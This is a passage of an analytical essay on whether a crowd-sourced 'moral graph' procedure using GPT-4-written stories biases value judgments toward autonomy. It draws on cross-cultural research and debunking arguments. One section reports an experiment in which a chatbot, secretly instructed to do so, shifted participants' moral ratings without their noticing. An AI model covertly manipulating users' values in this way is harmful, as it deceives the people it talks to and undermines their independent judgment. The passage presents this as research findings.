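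The drift figure counts only moves between finished cards, so it would not show the interview's effect. The interview could hide a drift by leaving few Divinity cards for the crowd to move away from. It could also create one, because a believer's card without the commandment may seem to lack substance beside a card about personal growth. As a simple check, coders could classify each participant's first message and final card by ethic, without knowing which message led to which card. If Divinity supplied 30% of the reasons in the messages and 10% in the cards, the interview or the card-writing removed most of it. People might also become less religious in their reasoning simply by talking longer, so a new trial should give half the participants an interviewer that accepts a command or a duty as a final answer. That interviewer could then ask what they pay attention to when they try to obey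 it well, which would still produce a card in the usual format.

### What both values were "really about"

Before GPT-4 writes a transition story, it writes what both values were really about. For discipline and curiosity, it wrote that the underlying reason for instilling discipline was to foster "a sense of achievement and personal growth", and that curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone.

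Only one of the four lines on the discipline card mentions achievement, but GPT-4 made achievement the purpose of the whole card. This left little chance that discipline would be preferred to curiosity. Participants who said the narrator became wiser had agreed only that curiosity serves achievement better than discipline does.

In a hypothetical version, GPT-4 answers that both values were about becoming someone other people can rely on. The next step might be to realize that a boy who has learned to finish dull work will keep his promises even when his interest fades. The story would then run more naturally from curiosity to discipline, with the same two cards.

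Showing every transition in both directions would not remove this problem, because a model could write the return to duty as another route to personal fulfilment. Duty would then again be judged by the standards of Autonomy.

Klingefjord and colleagues published only one example of the full chain of questions, but studies of language models offer indirect evidence about which goods a model is likely to name. Many of these studies use moral foundations theory, a later scheme by Haidt and others. Its care, fairness and liberty foundations roughly match Autonomy; loyalty and authority match Community; and sanctity matches Divinity.

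Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 moral violations from 0 to 4 and compared their ratings with those of a national sample of Americans. On average, the models were harsher than people on violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient on violations of authority, sanctity and especially loyalty. For almost every company, the more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, partly because they rest on a single human survey.

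Giving advice is more like telling stories than giving ratings is. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) collected 840 answers from three models to ten personal dilemmas, in versions for ten countries. Two other language models scored the answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The advice was 0.76 points more individualist than national survey results, and about 1.8 points more on arranged marriage and on women's careers after marriage. But it was 0.26 points more deferential than the surveys on challenging a manager, and nearly matched them on religion versus career. These figures are rough, since the survey item used for arranged marriage was about divorce.

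A lean toward Autonomy doesn't have to involve contempt for authority. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a moral foundations questionnaire to ten American and ten Chinese models. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. When they removed one foundation at a time, only care explained the gap, not authority or purity.

The evidence on Divinity is more mixed. Kucuk and Kocyigit (2023), in *Western, Religious or Spiritual*, tested models of the generation that wrote the transition stories, including GPT-4. In 100 everyday dilemmas, the models chose secular Western principles over Abrahamic and spiritual ones about 75% of the time. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), appeals to divine command made up at most 3% of the models' moral reasoning in any language. Duty-based reasoning was the most common kind in Hindi, at 38%.

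On the other side, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two violations was worse. On average, four of the five ranked sanctity second or third among seven kinds of violation and loyalty last. These rankings were quite unstable, since reversing the order of each pair changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. Still, a model can evidently condemn a degrading act without giving God as the reason. The reasons matter more than the verdicts for a story generator, so the rarity of appeals to divine command is the more relevant finding.

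None of these studies covered transition stories, but together they make it likely that a model, when asked for a shared good, will name someone's growth or well-being more often than a duty, and will rarely name God's will.

### Can a story move a vote?

A biased story could influence participants' moral judgments, as a chatbot did in one experiment. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgments. It pushed low ratings of immorality up and high ratings down. Among the 26 people in the analysis who had given low ratings, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which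 suggests that they didn't notice the pressure. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people repeat them, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

GPT-4 was not told to argue with participants, and a short story is less persuasive than a conversation. But GPT-4 was told to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so every story favors the transition it describes.

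Klingefjord and colleagues compare the stories to deliberation, in which people hear reasons and then vote with better information. An experiment from May 2023 raises a doubt about this comparison. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. When ChatGPT advised pushing him and gave an argument, 70% said it was right, compared with 27% when it argued against pushing him. When ChatGPT gave its advice without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, so people followed the recommendation about equally with or without reasons. A transition story also contains a recommendation, because the narrator always ends up with the second value and is glad of it. People's views on discipline and curiosity may well be harder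 to sway than their views on trolley problems, but the experiment didn't test this.

An experiment could test this by varying the shared good while keeping the cards and the direction fixed. For each pair, the model would write three stories, naming an Autonomy good, a Community good and a Divinity good respectively, and each participant would read one at random. A fourth group would see only the two cards. If 80% approved the move to curiosity when it served achievement and 45% when it served being reliable, much of the original agreement would be due to GPT-4's first answer.

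Models should be able to write such stories. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found that 14 models represent loyalty, authority and sanctity internally as distinct concepts. Strengthening one of these representations predictably shifted the model's moral judgments. An ordinary instruction to name a duty or a sacred good may be enough, and human readers can check that the stories are equally well written.

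### Advising a stranger

People may give a stranger different advice from the advice they follow themselves. Imagine a helpline volunteer who gave up a job abroad because her parents needed her at home. When a stranger calls with the same choice, she asks him what he wants and what he could live with. She has never met his parents, won't bear the consequences and has no standing to tell him what he owes them. She still thinks she did her duty by going home. But the card she contributes to a moral graph could be about respecting the caller's choice.

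Klingefjord and colleagues list a version of this problem as a limitation, noting that the best values for a language model may differ from those for a person, as with a chatbot and a human therapist. Changing participants' roles during the procedure also makes the problem worse. They begin as advisers to a chatbot, then describe choices from their own lives, and then approve a card that starts with "ChatGPT should". In the discipline example, they next read about a narrator who gives up discipline in his or her own life, but the resulting arrow ranks two values for a chatbot that advises parents. A participant could think the narrator was wise to follow a passion for astronomy without thinking that parents should stop insisting on homework.

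One result from the trial fits the idea that many cards describe good advice in general. The researchers showed participants a mix of cards from their own scenario and the other two, and asked which were wise to apply. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalize. But a value that applies equally well to questions about an abortion, a lazy son and the weapons of rioters may describe how to answer questions more than how to live. The system had also picked cards that resembled the participant's own, which would narrow any gap between the two rates.

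The adviser's role may affect religious people especially, and in different ways. In Jensen and McKenzie's study, mainline adults used Divinity more for private than for public issues, and evangelical adults did the reverse. Jensen and McKenzie interpret this as a disagreement about what society's common moral language should be. Advising an unknown user through a chatbot seems closer to speaking in public than to making a private decision. If so, mainline Protestants would tend to leave God out of their cards even when they rely on God in their own lives. Evangelicals might keep God in, as the woman in the transcript tried to do. A sample with many mainline Protestants could therefore produce a graph that contains little Divinity and understates how much sacred reasons matter to the people who made it.

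Advisers don't always defer to strangers. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares advice from online communities with advice from language models. In the communities, language that authorized action outnumbered language that affirmed values or feelings by five to one, while in the models' advice the ratio was about one to four. Human advisers were willing to tell someone to leave a partner. So respect for the stranger's choice may be something people want from a chatbot more than from advisers in general. *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), a study of Muslim families in Bangladesh, recommends that AI avoid presenting itself as the final judge of family concerns, and says it can help people find religious information without claiming religious authority. A family could want this restraint from a chatbot because it thinks authority belongs to parents and scholars. The family's card would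 then look like Autonomy, although the reason behind it came from Community or Divinity.

A new trial could measure the effect of the role by randomly assigning participants to three versions of the question. One group would say what ChatGPT should consider when advising the girl, another what they would say to their own daughter, and a third what they would consider if the decision were theirs. Each group's stories would need to match its question, so the first group would read about an adviser who learned to advise differently and the third about someone who learned to live differently. With 500 participants, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 11 percentage points for a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a card is mainly about Autonomy. If 80% of the cards for ChatGPT were mainly about Autonomy but only 50% of the cards for people's own decisions were,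 the role would account for much of the apparent preference for Autonomy in the graph. The arrows might still be good guidance for a chatbot, but they would be weak evidence that people had outgrown duty or faith in their own lives.

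## How the three ethics vary between groups and change over time

The direction of value upgrades could also depend on who answers the questions. If a drift toward Autonomy comes from the sample's culture, it should appear in crowds that already reason mainly about individuals and weaken or reverse in crowds that don't. Testing this requires knowing roughly how much groups differ, and whether the outlook of 500 Americans in 2023 came from their country, their religion or the period.

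### The religious divide within countries

For *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, Jensen (1998) interviewed 80 adults aged 35 to 55 in India and the United States. In each country she chose people likely to be either religiously conservative or religiously liberal. They discussed their own moral experiences and general issues such as divorce and suicide during a terminal illness. In both countries, liberals used the Ethic of Autonomy more than conservatives did and the Ethic of Divinity less. The two groups did not differ in their use of the Ethic of Community.

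Answers about suicide were very similar in India and the United States. A conservative Hindu said that God gives life and will one day take it back, and that people who interfere destroy their souls. A conservative American left the matter in God's hands and worried about what the person would lose in eternity. Liberals in both countries said that nobody should have to bear so much pain. American liberals tended more than Indian liberals toward what Jensen calls hyperindividualism, and they used Autonomy more on a few issues. But whether people were religiously liberal predicted their use of Autonomy and Divinity better than their country did.

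The divide can also appear within a single denomination. For *Culture wars*, published a year earlier, Jensen asked 60 fundamentalist and 60 mainline Baptists about issues such as divorce and abortion. The two groups reasoned in markedly different ways, although again they hardly differed on Community. Within each group, young, midlife and older adults gave much the same kinds of reasons. Recording only that participants are Baptist would miss the difference between the groups, but asking whether scripture has the final word on right and wrong would probably reveal it.

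The moral graph trial balanced its participants by party but not by religion. Party is a poor substitute for religion, since there are secular Republicans and devout Democrats. In a hypothetical example, two samples each contain 250 Republicans and 250 Democrats, so both would pass the trial's check on party. In the first, half of the Republicans and a tenth of the Democrats reason like the evangelical adults whom Jensen and McKenzie interviewed, and everyone else reasons like the mainline adults. About 17% of the reasons given in this sample fall under Divinity and 43% under Autonomy. In the second sample, only a tenth of the Republicans and 2% of the Democrats reason like the evangelicals, and the shares are 10% for Divinity and 51% for Autonomy.

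A shortage of conservative believers would mainly affect the arrows between Divinity and Autonomy. It is less clear that it could explain a move from Community to Autonomy, which is how some coders would classify the step from discipline to curiosity. In Jensen's 1998 interviews and her study of Baptists, religious liberals and conservatives seemed to care about Community to a similar degree. In the Presbyterian interviews, however, evangelical adults gave more Community reasons than mainline adults did.

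### Students in Britain and Brazil

Questionnaires can cover more people than interviews, but the main comparison between countries used students. Guerra and Giner-Sorolla (2010), in *The Community, Autonomy, and Divinity Scale (CADS)*, first tried their questionnaire on 275 British students, about half of whom had no religion. They then compared 97 other British-born students with 288 students in the northeast of Brazil. The Brazilians were much more religious, averaging 3.25 on a five-point scale of personal religiosity, compared with 2.03 for the British. Even so, Guerra and Giner-Sorolla report only one difference in the three ethics, which is that the Brazilians gave more weight to religious rules. In both countries, students endorsed Autonomy most and Divinity least.

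Participants in the two countries may have agreed because they were students. Guerra and Giner-Sorolla raise this possibility, and Haidt and colleagues had found that students in Brazil and Philadelphia reasoned alike. Several Community items and one Divinity item also worked differently in the two countries, which makes comparisons of averages less reliable. Anyone who repeats the moral graph trial abroad will face the same sampling problem. If online recruitment in Brazil or Nigeria mostly reaches young graduates, a graph that resembles the American one might show only that young graduates in different countries hold similar values.

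Studies outside universities, or with a wider range of countries, could have quite different results. Guerra and Giner-Sorolla cite a 2001 comparison in which Americans mostly gave Autonomy reasons while people in the Philippines used all three ethics.

They also found that scores on Autonomy and Divinity were unrelated among the first 275 students, so a student who cared a lot about divine law was no less likely to care about individual rights. This affects how to interpret an arrow, because a transition story makes the two ethics compete when participants judge whether someone who moved from one value to the other became wiser. A participant might approve a move from scripture to conscience and still rate both very highly on a questionnaire.

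### Rising individualism and widening gaps

Even if the Americans in the trial had perfectly represented their country, they would have done so only at one moment. Santos, Varnum and Grossmann (2017), in *Global Increases in Individualism*, examined 51 years of data from 78 countries and found that individualism was rising in most of them, although differences between cultures remained large. The Association for Psychological Science puts the worldwide increase at roughly 12% since 1960. People report placing more importance than before on friends relative to family, on independence in their children, and on free expression.

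This kind of individualism overlaps with the Ethic of Autonomy but is not the same. In the British and Brazilian studies, people who scored high on Autonomy tended to see themselves as independent and equal to others. Competitive individualism, or trying to outdo other people, was unrelated to Autonomy in the first British student sample. The measure based on friends and family is even further from the ethic. It counts a man as more individualist when he sees less of his cousins and more of his friends, though he may take his duties to those friends as seriously as his grandfather took those to kin.

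The best-known explanation of the trend comes from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Inglehart argued that economic development moves people away from obedience to the group and toward self-expression and individual choice. Welzel calls these later values "emancipative" and argues that wealth and security lead people to adopt them, and that they then help democracy grow.

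If development had this effect everywhere, countries should become more alike as poorer ones catch up. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this in 2024 with the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981. They used 40 questions that appeared in all seven waves, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. On 27 of the 40 questions, the national averages moved further apart. The standard deviation of those averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality can be justified and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child.

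Much of this came from a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Emancipative values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about level in Asia and Africa. The gap widened mainly in the earlier waves and has grown more slowly since.

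Individualism can rise in most countries while the gaps between them widen, if it rises fastest where it was already high. For example, Jackson and Medvedev compare Canada and Hong Kong, where income per person roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the view that homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. They suggest that wealth may affect values differently in different regions. But both averages also rose by about half, so one could equally say that Hong Kong changed at the same proportional rate from a lower start.

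The seven questions on which answers diverged most include the importance of obedience in children and the justifiability of abortion, and two of the trial's three scenarios were about a disobedient son and a girl considering an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore asked Americans about subjects on which rich Western countries had been moving away from the rest of the world for 40 years. One would expect people in such a country to prefer curiosity to discipline, whether or not that is wise.

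Country and religion may also affect different moves between the ethics. The questions that diverged most were the ones that separate obedience from individual freedom. How strongly a question separated sacred from secular outlooks did not significantly predict its divergence. This suggests that nationality would matter most for moves between Community and Autonomy, while Jensen's interviews suggest that religion matters most for moves between Divinity and Autonomy. The distinction is rough because the survey records people's verdicts but not their reasons. One person may reject abortion because of scripture and another because of the child's interests.

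*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a newer survey, covers 150 norms about ordinary behavior and 25,422 people in 90 societies. More permissive norms would fit a general move toward Autonomy, but people can also stop objecting to a behavior because they no longer find it interesting.

### Prosperity or Western influence

One interpretation of these trends is that prosperity lets people act on a desire for choice they always had. A daughter with a salary can defy her family more easily than one who depends on them for food, shelter and a husband. On this view, people in poorer countries would come to value choice too if they had the same security. The other interpretation is that schools, films and the internet have spread a Western ideal of the self-directed individual, which people elsewhere adopt much as they adopt Western clothes.

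Santos and colleagues' results favor the first interpretation, since they link rising individualism mainly to incomes, education, urban life and white-collar work. However, education fits both interpretations, because it raises incomes and exposes students to foreign ideas. Jackson and Medvedev cite an analysis which found that more educated people around the world are culturally closer to Americans.

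Other evidence doesn't fit well with either the prosperity account or the Western influence account. In Europe, richer countries had values further from the world average than poorer ones did, but Jackson and Medvedev found no such pattern in Asia or Africa. China is an even clearer exception to the prosperity account. The Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World* reports that individualist values there declined while the economy grew. American films and websites became much easier to get in Asia and Africa during these decades, yet emancipative values hardly changed there. People often prefer programs from their own region, and those who watch foreign programs don't necessarily adopt the values in them.

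Jackson and Medvedev suggest a third possibility, that wealth gives non-Western countries the confidence to reaffirm their own traditions. They don't claim to have shown causation, which would be difficult with their data because wealth, schooling and foreign contact tend to increase together.

### Two communities in northern Thailand

*Negotiating Identities in a Globalized World* (McKenzie, Leighton and colleagues, 2022) brings together psychologist Jessica McKenzie's research on adolescents in the city of Chiang Mai and in a rural community 25 miles away, where most had no high-speed internet. In interviews about their own moral experiences, the city adolescents used Autonomy more and Community less than either their parents or the rural adolescents did. The rural adolescents reasoned much like their parents.

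The two groups often discussed the same practice in different terms. City adolescents thought sex work was acceptable if the person had chosen it, while rural adolescents were more likely to find it understandable if the money helped the family. Both groups made merit, which in Buddhism means earning good karma through acts such as giving food to monks. A boy in the city hoped his merit would help him get into a good university, and a girl there wanted to be born rich in her next life. A rural girl made merit for her parents, who were too busy growing rice to go to the temple.

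McKenzie's *Divinity Revised* found the same pattern in interviews gathered over a year. Rural adolescents used Divinity more than city adolescents, and they tended to combine it with Community, while city adolescents combined it with Autonomy. Something similar could easily happen in a moral graph. An arrow from "merit for my parents" to "merit for my future" would keep its religious content but move from Community toward Autonomy, so a coder who looked only for declining religion would miss the change.

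Thai adolescents watch Korean and Japanese television, follow Korean and Japanese fashion, and think about moving to Japan or Singapore as well as to the West, so the change isn't simply Westernization. They also keep some older duties. In one of McKenzie's studies, 70% of the city adolescents planned to give something back to their parents within ten years, by sending money, taking them traveling or living with or near them. McKenzie and Jensen found that duty to parents persisted among the people most exposed to globalization, and that some Autonomy values had adapted to fit alongside it. TDRI, a Thai research institute, concluded from surveys in 2007, 2013 and 2018 that young and old Thais differ less than people believe.

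People can also respond to contact with the West in opposite ways. *Thai and American doctors on medical ethics* (2013) identifies two approaches to medical ethics and suggests that one may reflect assimilation to Western influence and the other resistance to it. The second approach draws on Buddhist principles and stresses the doctor's good character.

The Thai comparison can't separate the effects of prosperity from those of foreign influence, because the city differs from the countryside in both. It also doesn't yet show whether the difference lasts beyond youth. McKenzie has since collected data that could help with the second problem. According to the HD&C lab's *IAIR + IACCP 2025*, she returned in 2022 to interview people she had first met as adolescents in 2012, and again in 2023 to study a new group of adolescents in the same places. If the first group has moved back toward Community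 in its late twenties, age probably explains part of the gap. If rural adolescents in 2023 reason like city adolescents in 2012, the spread of phones and fast internet becomes a more likely cause. McKenzie and her students presented work from the project at conferences in 2024 and 2025.

### What each explanation predicts

To find out what produces a drift, it would be especially useful to sample evangelical Americans, secular Americans, and orthodox Hindus in a temple town such as Bhubaneswar, where Shweder did his interviews. Each group should judge the same pairs of cards, in stories that run in both directions. If each group built its own graph instead, a secular crowd might produce almost only Autonomy cards and so show little drift, even if it strongly preferred that ethic.

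The table gives the preference each explanation would lead one to expect for pairs that cross between Autonomy and another ethic.

| Explanation | Evangelical Americans | Secular Americans | Orthodox Hindus in a temple town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample culture | Toward Divinity, and perhaps Community | Toward Autonomy | Toward Community and Divinity |
| Wisdom open to anyone | The same value in each pair as the other samples | The same value in each pair as the other samples | The same value in each pair as the other samples |
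| Effect of the procedure | Toward Autonomy, until the stories name a wider range of goods | Toward Autonomy, until the stories name a wider range of goods | Toward Autonomy, until the stories name a wider range of goods |

The wisdom explanation depends on all three samples agreeing, whichever ethic they favor. A follower of Kohlberg would expect them to favor Autonomy, but it would fit the explanation just as well if all three thought that the person who learned to keep her promises to a choir had become wiser than the person who followed her curiosity.

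If all three samples moved toward Autonomy, either wisdom or the procedure could explain it. Rewriting the stories around duties and sacred goods would help separate the two, because a preference that survived the rewriting would be hard to attribute to the stories. The samples' culture could also explain the agreement if recruitment went wrong, for example if the people in the temple-town sample were mostly students.

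If the secular sample moved toward Autonomy and the other two moved away from it, the natural explanation would be sample culture. A defender of the wisdom explanation could reply that moral graphs tie each arrow to a context. Perhaps leaving one's parents' home is wise in Chicago and unwise in Bhubaneswar, and both crowds judged correctly. This reply could explain away any result unless the stories specified the circumstances, such as a woman in Chicago with a good job and healthy parents, and all three samples judged her case. If they still disagreed about whether she became wiser, a difference in context would no longer be a good explanation.

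The language of the trial could cause a similar confusion. *One Model, Many Morals* found that language models rely on duty more than on any other kind of reason when they work in Hindi. If the Hindu participants read stories that a model wrote in an Indian language, a move toward Community might come from the model. Human translations of the same stories would avoid this.

The results will probably reflect both the stories and the culture of the sample. In a hypothetical example using the model's usual stories, the preference for moves toward Autonomy is 50 percentage points in the secular sample, 30 in the evangelical sample and 20 in the temple town. With stories that name a wider range of goods, the figures fall to 25, 5 and −5. The change of stories causes the 25-point drop in all three samples. The 30-point gap between the secular sample and the temple town remains, and the simplest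 explanation is a difference in culture. A study that used only the usual stories would have found that all three samples favored moves toward Autonomy.

Jensen's 1998 study suggests adding religiously liberal Indians as a fourth sample. Religious outlook would matter more than country if they agreed with the secular Americans, while something about living in India would matter more if they agreed with the temple town. The result could differ between pairs, with liberal Indians closer to the Americans on scripture but to their orthodox neighbors on obeying parents.

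Americans who have left evangelical churches or joined them as adults could provide another test, because they know both outlooks from experience. The sample-culture explanation predicts that each group will prefer the values it holds now. If wisdom is open to anyone, the two groups should agree more than people who have lived with only one outlook. Neither group is typical, because people who leave a church often had reasons to be unhappy there.

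The test could first be run within the United States. If 250 evangelical and 250 secular Americans each judged three stories, with half of the stories overall moving toward Autonomy and half away from it, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' preferences would be a little over 10 percentage points. Jensen's interviews give good reason to expect a larger difference than that on moves between Divinity and Autonomy. Failing to find one would seriously weaken the sample-culture explanation, because these are the moves where it should hold best.

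## Whether a cultural cause would discredit an upgrade

Suppose someone ran the test on evangelical and secular Americans, and each group preferred moves toward the outlook it already had. Many people would conclude that the endorsements reflect the voters' culture and are no guide to wisdom. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it attacks a belief by explaining its origin.

The origin of a view often seems irrelevant to its merits. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, anyone who wants to refute Marx has to find flaws in his reasons. But Kahane thinks that origins sometimes matter. A woman who decides what to believe by flipping a coin has no justification for her belief, because how the coin lands is unrelated to the truth.

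Applied to a moral graph, the argument runs as follows:

1. Endorsed upgrades drift toward Autonomy.
2. The sample's culture would produce that drift whether or not Autonomy is wiser.
3. A judgment that would be the same either way is no evidence of wisdom.
4. So these endorsements are no evidence of wisdom.

As Kahane stresses, a debunking argument can take away the support for a belief but can't show that the belief is false. Autonomy might still be wiser, even if the crowd has given nobody a reason to think so. The argument doesn't favor duty or sanctity either, since people in Bhubaneswar grew up in a culture just as people in Hyde Park did. The philosopher Peter Singer suspects that common views on euthanasia are left over from two thousand years of Christianity, but Kahane similarly warns that Nietzsche would have thought the same of Singer's own utilitarianism.

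Nobody has established premise 1. The few published upgrades are consistent with either no drift or a large one, depending on who codes them. The other premises matter only if there is a drift, so the rest of the argument has to assume one.

### Does culture settle the answer?

To establish premise 2, a debunker has to show that culture explains the endorsements so fully that recognizing a real improvement played no part. Evidence that culture influences the voters isn't enough, because every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth. In Kahane's example, Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no objection to the theory of relativity. A gap between two crowds isn't enough either, because both could be responding partly to the merits of a move and partly to their upbringing.

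Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when learning about such an influence should make a person less confident. Her first example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he probably accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

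Vavova argues that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments that led them to it. She imagines an experiment in which participants read data about pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that they had subliminally primed half of the participants to reach this conclusion. A participant can't reasonably conclude that she wasn't primed just because she believes pet therapy works. Cohen was in a similar position, because he considered the two universities equally good and at least one group of graduates had to be wrong. If he had known that Harvard students were especially likely to be swayed by a charismatic teacher, he could have kept his view.

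A secular American who approves a move from family duty to self-discovery might learn that thoughtful people in a temple town rejected it. By Vavova's standard, she should become less sure unless she has an independent reason to think that her upbringing made her the better judge. That reason can't be that her upbringing taught her to value autonomy, but it could be evidence that people in the other town are punished for giving the wrong answer, since fear distorts answers whichever view is correct. Her culture's influence alone should not make her less sure. White similarly argues in *The epistemology of enculturation* that neither cultural influence nor awareness of it is enough to make a belief irrational.

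Vavova puts the burden of proof on the doubter. She rejects the stricter rule that people must first prove their own reliability, because it leads to skepticism about nearly everything. Her view seems right for a participant deciding whether to keep a belief, but too generous to a developer who wants to train a model on the participants' verdicts. The developer is choosing a measuring instrument, and having no special reason to distrust an instrument isn't enough reason to rely on it.

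The phrase "whether or not Autonomy is wiser" raises a further difficulty. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, notes serious concerns about asking what people would have believed if a moral truth had been false. Many philosophers think that there is no possible situation in which such a truth is false. A moral graph allows an easier question because it contains many upgrades. Presumably only some of the moves toward Autonomy are gains, and researchers can ask whether the crowd tells these apart from the rest.

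In a constructed pair of stories, a woman stops obeying a brother who beats her, and a man stops visiting his dying father so he can play more golf. Both give up a family duty for an individual choice, but hardly any tradition would call the golfer wiser. If the crowd approved both moves at the same rate, premise 2 would look very strong. If it approved the first far more often, something besides a liking for autonomy must be influencing its judgments. These easy cases would be a useful first test, though they can't establish how well the crowd handles hard ones.

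### What a leaning crowd's vote is worth

Premise 3 is true, but it applies only when a judgment really would be the same either way. A crowd can lean toward Autonomy and still have some ability to distinguish better moves from worse ones. In the following constructed example, each move is as likely to be a gain as not before anyone votes. The crowd accepts moves toward Autonomy 90% of the time when they are wiser and 60% of the time when they are not. For moves toward Community, the rates are 40% and 10%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an accepted move is wiser:

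Toward Autonomy: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

Toward Community: (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

The table adds what a rejection would show.

| Move | Accepted if wiser | Accepted if not | Probability it is wiser, if accepted | Probability it is wiser, if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward Autonomy | 90% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Toward Community | 40% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

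The two acceptance rates differ by 30 percentage points in both rows, but their ratio matters more. The crowd is only 1.5 times as likely to accept a move toward Autonomy when the move is wiser as when it isn't, compared with four times as likely for a move toward Community. We can therefore learn more from upgrades that go against the crowd's leaning than from those that follow it. This also applies to rejections, because this crowd rarely rejects a move toward Autonomy, and when it does, the move is probably flawed.

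If the crowd accepted moves toward Autonomy 90% of the time in both cases, an endorsement would leave the probability at 0.5 and the debunking argument would succeed completely. At the rates in the table, an endorsement is weak evidence, so concluding that it is no evidence goes too far.

The graph can drift toward Autonomy even when the stories contain as many real gains in one direction as in the other. Suppose the crowd judges 100 stories in each direction, and half of each set describe real gains. It will accept about 75 moves toward Autonomy and 25 toward Community. If every move spans the full distance between the two ethics, the drift in Autonomy is +0.50. Of the 75 accepted moves toward Autonomy, 45 (60%) are real gains, compared with 20 of the 25 (80%) toward Community. The quarter of the arrows that run against the drift are therefore the better place to start looking for wisdom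 in this graph.

A biased crowd's vote against its leaning is strong evidence only if the crowd accepts such moves much more often when they are wiser than when they are not. If it accepted moves toward Community 40% of the time when they were wiser and 30% when they were not, an acceptance would raise the probability that a move was wiser only to 0.57.

The starting odds also affect the conclusion, so two people can both learn from the crowd and still disagree. A follower of Kohlberg might start by thinking that moves toward Autonomy have an 80% chance of being gains and moves toward Community a 20% chance. With the rates in the table, acceptance raises these to 86% and 50%. For a traditionalist who starts with the opposite expectations, the chances rise to 27% for Autonomy and 94% for Community.

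A larger crowd can make the problem worse, although Klingefjord and colleagues want a process that yields wiser values as more people take part. If the rates in the table describe individual voters who judge independently, and a majority decides, a move toward Autonomy that is not wiser would win about 79% of the time with 15 voters and about 98% of the time with 101. A majority in favor would then be almost no evidence that a move toward Autonomy is wiser. Moves toward Community would almost never win, even when they are wiser. Only the size of the majority would still distinguish wiser moves toward Autonomy, which would get about 90% of the vote, from those that are not wiser, which would get about 60%.

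Crowds with opposite leanings can partly correct each other. A temple-town crowd with the rates reversed would accept moves toward Autonomy 40% of the time when the moves are wiser and 10% of the time when they are not. If both crowds accept such a move, the probability that it is wiser rises from 0.5 to 0.86. If the first crowd accepts it and the temple-town crowd rejects it, the probability stays at 0.5. This calculation assumes the crowds make their mistakes independently, but a slanted story might fool both.

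### Huemer's case for trusting a culture

Premise 2 treats culture and wisdom as competing explanations, but people learn true things from their culture. The philosopher Michael Huemer makes this point in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He believes the Earth is 4.5 billion years old because experts in his society say so, and he couldn't explain how they worked it out. If he had been born in ancient Egypt, he would have trusted the experts there and believed something false. He still knows the age of the Earth, because scientists arrived at it by a reliable method.

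Huemer thinks the same is true of slavery. Most people who condemn it do so because someone taught them to, but their society came to condemn it through a process that tends to correct moral mistakes. If he is right, Americans might lean toward Autonomy because earlier generations discovered something about it, and premise 2 would be false.

Huemer's evidence is the spread of liberal values, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless coercion and violence. Every country has outlawed slavery. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. By modern standards, no country was a democracy in 1800, and about half are now. Huemer argues that chance can't explain why attitudes on so many issues moved in the same direction, for centuries and nearly everywhere. He thinks the simplest explanation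 is that liberalism is correct and people are gradually finding this out.

In Huemer's account of how this could happen, a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than their neighbors and notice an error the rest have missed. They can't reach the whole truth, because it is very hard to hold a view far from everyone else's. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers extended toleration to atheists too. A moral graph also records small steps, so Huemer's account would suit its defenders.

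Critics have explained the trend without invoking moral truth. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, points out that the changes were not independent. Movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after a war that had shocked many of them. People had questioned slavery long before the campaign against it gained force, but Hopster cites historical work suggesting that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labor offered a workable alternative.

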